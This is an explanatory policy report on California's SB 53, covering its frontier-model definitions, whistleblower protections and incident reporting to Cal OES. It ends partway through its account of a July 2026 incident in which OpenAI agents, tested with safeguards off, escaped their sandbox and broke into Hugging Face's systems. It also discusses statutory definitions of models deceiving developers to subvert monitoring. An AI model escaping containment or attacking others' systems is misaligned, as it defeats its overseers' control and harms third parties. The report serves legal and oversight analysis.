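# California's SB 53: whistleblower channels, incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and confidentiality

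## What SB 53 is, whom it binds and who supported it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that regulates the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build such models must publish how they manage severe risks and report certain dangerous events to the state. The law also bars them from retaliating against employees who warn of those risks.

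Much of what anyone knows about the dangers of a new AI model comes from tests and records inside the company that built it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that these companies also hold much of the technical expertise needed to judge the risks. State officials have no independent view of a model still in testing, so they learn of trouble only if the company or someone who works there tells them. SB 53 tries to get information from both sources. Companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and employees may go to the Attorney General or to a federal authority.

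### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, was much stricter. It would have made developers write safety protocols before training a large model, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the system. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, a developer whose model caused death or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that the bill also required a full shutdown capability, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

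Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The veto message objected that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and convened a working group to supply the evidence that the governor thought the bill lacked. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led it. (Cuéllar later co-wrote the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic.)

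The group published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025 without endorsing any particular bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and outsiders get enough information to check them. The group observed that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation of law. An AI company can do something plainly risky, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports made in good faith. It also favoured a hybrid system for reporting incidents, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

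By then SB 53 already existed as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 Wiener expanded it to include the group's recommendations, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Amendments in early September cut much of it back. The table compares the law Newsom signed with the summer text, including changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in its 16 July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

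| Provision | Summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Company's assessments of risk from its own internal use of models | Published online | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
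| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Of the changes in the table, only the lower casualty figure widened the law. The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower clauses. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns", while Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed it to lobbying by the tech industry. In the signing statement, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for AI policy beyond California. But elsewhere he said that the bill "does a little, not enough", a remark quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

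### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can pass it with further training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

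A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are entities under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds that threshold. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in June does not become large until the following January.

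Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and review it every year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers covered by SB 53 as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. This count is best read as a minimum, because SB 53 creates no public register of covered companies and does not require transparency reports to state how much computing power went into a model. Outsiders can therefore count only developers whose training runs are public knowledge.

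Anthropic has acted as though the law binds it. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and its plan covered the risk evaluations and mitigations that only large frontier developers must publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is plausible but shaky, because the article also says that no existing model comes near the computing threshold, which conflicts with LawAI's count.

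The group of covered developers will probably grow. The law firm Baker Botts, writing on JD Supra, cites a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the definitions cover. In November 2026, Ziosi still listed which companies to cover among the design questions facing California.

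### Catastrophic risk

Most duties in SB 53 hang on the term "catastrophic risk". The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it has to come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The harm has to be very large: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. A single incident must produce that harm, the model must contribute to it materially, and the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

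- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes a model's output if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices is not property damage, so share losses in a market panic after an AI failure do not count towards the $1 billion.

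LawAI points out that an attack directed by humans falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large the damage. This would exclude, for example, a criminal gang directing a model through an attack on a hospital network. LawAI also doubts that the definition would cover a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, since no single incident would pass the threshold. Under SB 53, a foreseeable risk to people can be catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 of them.

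The whistleblower chapter, in California's Labor Code, repeats the definition but refers to foundation models where the companies' chapter refers to frontier models. An employee's warning can therefore concern a smaller model, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Because each company writes its own framework, it can reduce its risk of breaching the framework by committing to less.

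Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents (four kinds of event that the statute defines) and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If LawAI's January count was complete, the state could have fined only one company at that time, and xAI could have missed a reporting deadline without risking the $1 million penalty.

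Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, sees a deeper weakness in SB 53's lack of any systematic way to check whether companies comply. With the audits gone, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The reporting channels are therefore more important than their place in the statute suggests, since they have to reveal many of the violations that auditors would have found.

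### Supporters and opponents in 2025

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means that these advocacy groups promoted it from outside the Legislature. The committee's September list of supporters has dozens of names, including labour federations, child-safety groups, AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, and a single frontier AI company.

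That company was Anthropic. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that it was the first large AI developer to back the bill. In its endorsement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) welcomed the bill's "clear whistleblower protections", which covered both breaches of the act and specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. It also counted as achievements the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from models that companies use internally. Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices in the bill, but argued that without a legal duty, developers of ever more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

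Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, and it wanted SB 53 to go further in three respects. It considered the computing threshold an acceptable start but thought it might miss some powerful models. It also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and that regulators should have the power to update the rules. The September amendments had just removed a power of this kind, which would have let the Attorney General change by regulation who counted as a covered developer. Anthropic asked for no change to the whistleblower or incident rules.

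The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance on SB 53 from xAI and reports that Meta lobbied for federal law to override state AI rules. OpenAI appears on neither of the committee's lists, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as a former opponent that by August 2026 wanted the law strengthened.

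The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry associations, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless the Legislature amended it, in a joint letter that the committee printed. Their main complaint was that SB 53 sorted companies by size instead of looking at the risk of each model. They wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential model, and that the governor's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. The complaint was fair, but they overstated it by saying that the bill applied only to companies with $500 million in revenue, since smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

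The three associations also objected to the reporting rules themselves:

- **Whistleblowers.** They saw no reason to rewrite the law for one industry when California already protected employees who report illegal acts or unsafe working conditions. They found "specific and substantial danger" too subjective a test, above all in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. The working group had in effect answered the first point in June: an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.
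- **Confidential summaries.** They called a report every three months unnecessary, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of what Cal OES stored.
- **Deadlines and fines.** A company may not know all the facts within 15 days, they argued, and $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The final law has no such period, but it does let a company amend an incident report later.

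### Federal law

No federal measure has displaced SB 53 as of December 2026. The act does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Congress has passed no such preempting law, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived the idea of preempting state AI laws with a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years, which would seem to include duties on companies that train frontier models. Moses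 (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November but noted that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is also targeting California's laws.

A federal statute that replaced SB 53 might resemble it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the core elements of SB 53 and similar state bills are already serving as models for a possible federal law. Even without federal preemption, if Cal OES designates a federal incident reporting standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, a company can opt into that standard and meet SB 53's reporting requirements by complying with it.

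## Which employees are protected, and whom they may tell

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, long predates SB 53. It protects employees in every industry, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to deal with severe incidents. These employees are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

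### Covered employees

The California Legislature gave the new protection to the "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code has its own list of these incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property;
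- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a foundation model escapes control and causes death or injury;
- a foundation model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list of incidents that companies must report to Cal OES is narrower than the Labor Code's. It covers only frontier models, and it includes a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The Labor Code's wider wording allows more employees to qualify for protection but doesn't require companies to report more incidents. LawAI points out that the Labor Code's mention of property could extend protection to anyone who works on information security, since guarding the weights is one way to address the risk of theft. A court might instead protect only the safety team, or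 only the few members of it who handle catastrophic risk. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but thinks a court may have to decide.

### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a threat of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The employee may also report that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for companies, for instance by publishing a false statement about its models' risks.

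In either case, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the violation. This standard requires more than a sincere belief but less than proof, so a researcher with sound grounds for expecting mass casualties should keep the protection even if later tests show the model to be harmless.

A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and can report a missing document or a false statement that has hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press misread the statute when it reported in December 2025 that, unless employees predict a catastrophe, the law protects them only after someone has died or been injured. The requirement of actual harm comes from the list of critical safety incidents, which determines which employees are covered but does not limit what they may report.

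SB 53 protects the disclosure only if it goes to one of these recipients:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Employees do not have to try the internal route first. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, shares that doubt and also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means the state or US official. It is better read as the state official, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report to California's Legislature about these disclosures. The US Attorney General would in any case be a federal authority.

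Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which predates SB 53. Hotline staff must refer each call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents one. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a contract to a US Senate hearing in September 2024. He said departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. The San Francisco Public Press, which recounts this testimony, objects that SB 53 does not address such clawbacks of equity. Still, the ban on contracts that prevent protected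 disclosures would probably cover one that took away an employee's shares for going to the Attorney General, though it would not cover one that did so for talking to a newspaper.

Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights. They can keep a notice posted in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each covered employee acknowledges it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) presents both methods as compulsory, but the statute requires only one.

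### What section 1102.5 adds for everyone else

SB 53 expressly leaves section 1102.5 intact, including for employees who are not "covered employees" but want to report a violation of SB 53.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees of frontier developers | All employees, in any industry |
| What they may report | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Any suspected violation of law |
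| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or any colleague able to investigate or correct the problem |

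SB 53 has made section 1102.5 more useful at AI companies because it turned many safety promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must now follow its published framework, so any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach can report it. LawAI says employees can also report misleading statements about risk, missing transparency reports and incidents the company has failed to report. They can take any of these concerns to Cal OES because it is a government agency, even though section 1107.1 does not list it as a recipient.

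### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, must run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees can use it to report the same subjects they may report to the Attorney General, but they need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a violation.

The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share that report or its response with that person. LawAI values this quarterly sharing most because it shows the board what employees are worried about and whether the process works.

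SB 53 does not define "reasonable". LawAI warns that a company could assign the process to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. Nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to find out who made a report. If only covered employees can use the process and only a few people knew the facts, the company may be able to guess the reporter's identity easily.

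LawAI also argues that employees outside the covered group are protected if they use the process to report a suspected violation, since section 1102.5 protects reports to any colleague with authority to investigate. But SB 53 does not require the company to give them access to the process.

### Remedies for retaliation

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons.

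The employee can also ask a superior court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding, it must consider whether the developer's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The developer can still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

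A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It is less certain that the employee can recover other money, because section 1107.1 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig and LawAI expect that employees can claim damages, while Luskin predicts litigation over what relief is available. Section 1107.1 makes its remedies cumulative with those in other state laws, which supports the view that employees can claim damages. Luskin also notes that SB 53 leaves arbitration agreements in force, so some disputes may never reach a public court.

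The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, LawAI reports, which is at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply, because the clause that creates it does not list retaliation. Even the $10,000 fine may not cover every case, because it comes from section 1102.5, which concerns violations of law, and a covered employee may have reported a danger that violates no law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which dealt with an early draft, asked whether section 1102.5's penalties would apply, and the final text does not expressly settle the question.

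### Five cases

Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier developer concludes that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company has followed its framework and published everything it should. The researcher is a covered employee and can take the concern to a manager or directly to the Attorney General. Before SB 53, section 1102.5 would not have protected this report, since no one had broken a law. But if the evidence supports a fear of no more than 30 deaths, the risk is not catastrophic and section 1107.1 does not protect the report either.

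A product engineer at the same company, who designs the user interface, sees the same test results and has the same fear. The engineer is probably not a covered employee, because that job does not include responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 does not apply either unless the engineer suspects a violation. But misleading the public about the test results would violate SB 53, and any employee with reasonable cause to think the company did so may report it. An engineer with a safety worry therefore has good reason to compare it with the company's published documents before telling anyone.

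A contractor hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses may understand its dangers better than an employee does, but has no protection under section 1107.1 or section 1102.5. The committee's analysis lists such testers, along with auditors, among the people the September 2025 amendments left out. According to LawAI, a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that the relationship should count as employment. With that possibility in mind, Greenberg Traurig suggests that developers review their contracts with outside firms, because California defines "employee" and joint employers broadly.

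Suppose the safety researcher gives the test results to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Neither is a permitted recipient, so the company may dismiss the researcher for the disclosure, even if the danger is real and imminent. If the researcher had also told the Attorney General, and that report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher for the leak alone.

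The last case is a covered employee who uses the anonymous process in good faith but with little evidence, perhaps a rumour from another team. The company must accept the report and send monthly updates. If it works out who the employee is and retaliates, the employee has no claim under section 1107.1, because protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI identified this mismatch between the good-faith and reasonable-cause standards. It undermines the process, because early, uncertain warnings are the ones a company can most usefully investigate.

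### The dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

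ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' differing account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

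All three may well have been covered employees, but on the public facts section 1107.1 does not protect them. METR is a private organisation, so telling it something is not a protected disclosure under that section or section 1102.5, whatever the information was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. The researchers might have a claim if they had earlier reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to a manager and that report had contributed to their dismissal, but neither side has described one. They wrote their letter to the oversight groups after they were dismissed, so it cannot have been the cause. If OpenAI had authorised Korbak to share what he shared, the dismissal may have been unfair, but that would not mean OpenAI broke SB 53, and nothing public shows that it did.

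Another dispute, *Kim v. X.AI*, falls outside the new sections because it concerns a dismissal in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The plaintiff sued in June 2026, but SB 53 has no clause making it retroactive, so any whistleblower claim over the dismissal has to rest on older law. Besides section 1102.5, that law includes a claim, recognised by California's courts, for dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this claim already gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported suit appears to have invoked section 1107.1.

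### Criticisms, and the case for a narrow rule

Most criticism concerns what the Legislature removed in the last weeks. Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines with more restrictive language. Winshell reported that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions, but Wiener's office would not say who asked for which change. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy both supported an early draft but regretted the result.

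Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrowing. Gandhi argued that if more people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate concern about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. LawAI sees another advantage in the narrowing, because people who work on severe incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. The trade-secret argument is weaker than it looks, though, because Section 1107.1 protects disclosures only to officials and colleagues, and that limit would protect trade secrets just as well if every employee qualified.

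The exclusion of contractors is harder to justify. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's working group had recommended protecting them, and that federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, motor and rail industries do so. It adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Under Gandhi's argument, that is a reason to leave them out, since including them could more than double the number of people protected. But Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee a model without the company's conflicts of interest. A non-disclosure agreement can forbid such an evaluator from taking an ignored warning to a regulator, or even to the company's own board.

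Critics also object to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI calls it unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of significant danger to even one person. Luskin notes that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, has no threshold for deaths or dollar losses and would cover contractors. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need a crystal ball to know whether a danger was large enough. That overstates the problem, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it is, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career may well agree with her.

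Discussing the early draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths, the AI Whistleblower Initiative acknowledged that a high figure spares the state hundreds of reports about small risks and protects trade secrets. But it doubted that so many reports would come, since only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people are in a position to make them. Business groups wanted a clear line between what employees may and may not report. A numerical threshold is hard to apply to a new kind of model, though, because nobody can reliably tell a risk of 40 deaths from a risk of 60.

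The critics disagree about public disclosure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted protection for employees who go public when the hotline has mishandled a report, when the danger is extremely urgent, or when they fear that a report would lead to the destruction of evidence. It cited the European Union's whistleblower directive as a precedent. Bullock thinks that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not have legal protection. Safety is also a reason for caution, because evidence that a model can help to build a weapon may itself help someone to build one. An exception for imminent danger would meet part of that concern, but SB 53 has none.

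If employees can safely warn only the authorities, the authorities need enough expertise to understand the warning. Ganz and Koch doubted that California had it. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, so the result shows only that some employees feel this distrust. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Perhaps the best practical argument for narrow eligibility is that an inexperienced office can more easily handle reports from a small group of experts. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

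## What companies must report to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The term covers few events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, and Cal OES concluded that the incident did not qualify.

### The four kinds of incident

Section 22757.11(d) of the California Business and Professions Code defines "critical safety incident". The table lists the four kinds, all of which concern only frontier models.

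| Event | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm as a result |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour |

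Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. For stolen weights or loss of control, one injured person is enough. A catastrophic risk presumably materialises only when the harm reaches the statutory threshold of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has no duty to report the theft until it leads to someone's death or injury. If a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital network, causing $200 million in damage, the developer must report the event only if a patient is harmed, because the damage is well below the $1 billion threshold.

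In the LawAI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that a government would learn little from reports of massive damage or loss of life. Only the definition covering deception can lead to a warning before anyone is hurt, and it has the most conditions.

### Filing a report

A report must contain four things:

- the date of the incident;
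- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could cover this list in a few sentences. The statute does not require it to report the cause of the incident or what it has done to prevent another.

Under SB 53, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. An analysis for the California Assembly counted the 15 days from the incident itself, which could be much earlier. The statute does not define discovery, so it is unclear when the 15 days begin if a developer receives an automated alert weeks before anyone there understands what caused it. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

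If a developer finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but it is unclear from the statute whether a prompt call to the police replaces the report to Cal OES, so a cautious company would do both. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident. For example, if thieves have stolen a model's weights and are about to use them in an attack, but have not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anybody.

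Companies file through an online portal linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's section of the agency's website. Members of the public, such as the victim of an attack or an outside researcher who noticed a model behaving strangely, can report critical safety incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

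SB 53 gives Cal OES almost no power to act on the reports it receives. It may pass a report to other parts of government, but it cannot order a company to answer questions, preserve evidence, let in inspectors or switch off a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need investigative powers because they often cannot know what to ask until after a serious event.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

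Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell Cal OES about in writing.

These internal-use summaries may be the only regular documents the state receives about a model that a company does not release. A company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and giving a model to outside evaluators does not count as release. An unreleased model may therefore never appear in such a report, even if it is more capable than any model on sale and runs with fewer safeguards.

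A company only has to summarise the risk assessments it has made. Its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that work. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty gives companies a reason to assess risks less rigorously or not at all.

### Compliance through a federal rule

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to these rules if it is equivalent or stricter and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES. From then on, breaching that standard also breaches SB 53.

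The federal standard need not require any report to California, so designating one could stop reports from reaching Cal OES. This was only theoretical in September 2026. The Governor of California complained in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) that no federal law made AI companies report dangerous incidents. In October, a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned work on incident reporting mechanisms, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Cal OES could designate a federal alternative without Congress passing a law, because a guidance document can qualify.

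### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

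On 8 July, agents running on these models reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

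Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach on 20 July and published an account on 21 July.

Three of the four definitions clearly do not apply:

- **Access to weights.** Nobody died or suffered an injury, so the intrusion would not qualify even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights.
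- **Catastrophic risk.** The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but again nobody was hurt.

That leaves deception.

### Did the models deceive their developer?

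SB 53's evaluation exclusion applies only to the incident definition that covers deception, so an injury during a test could still be reportable. Even within that definition, it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

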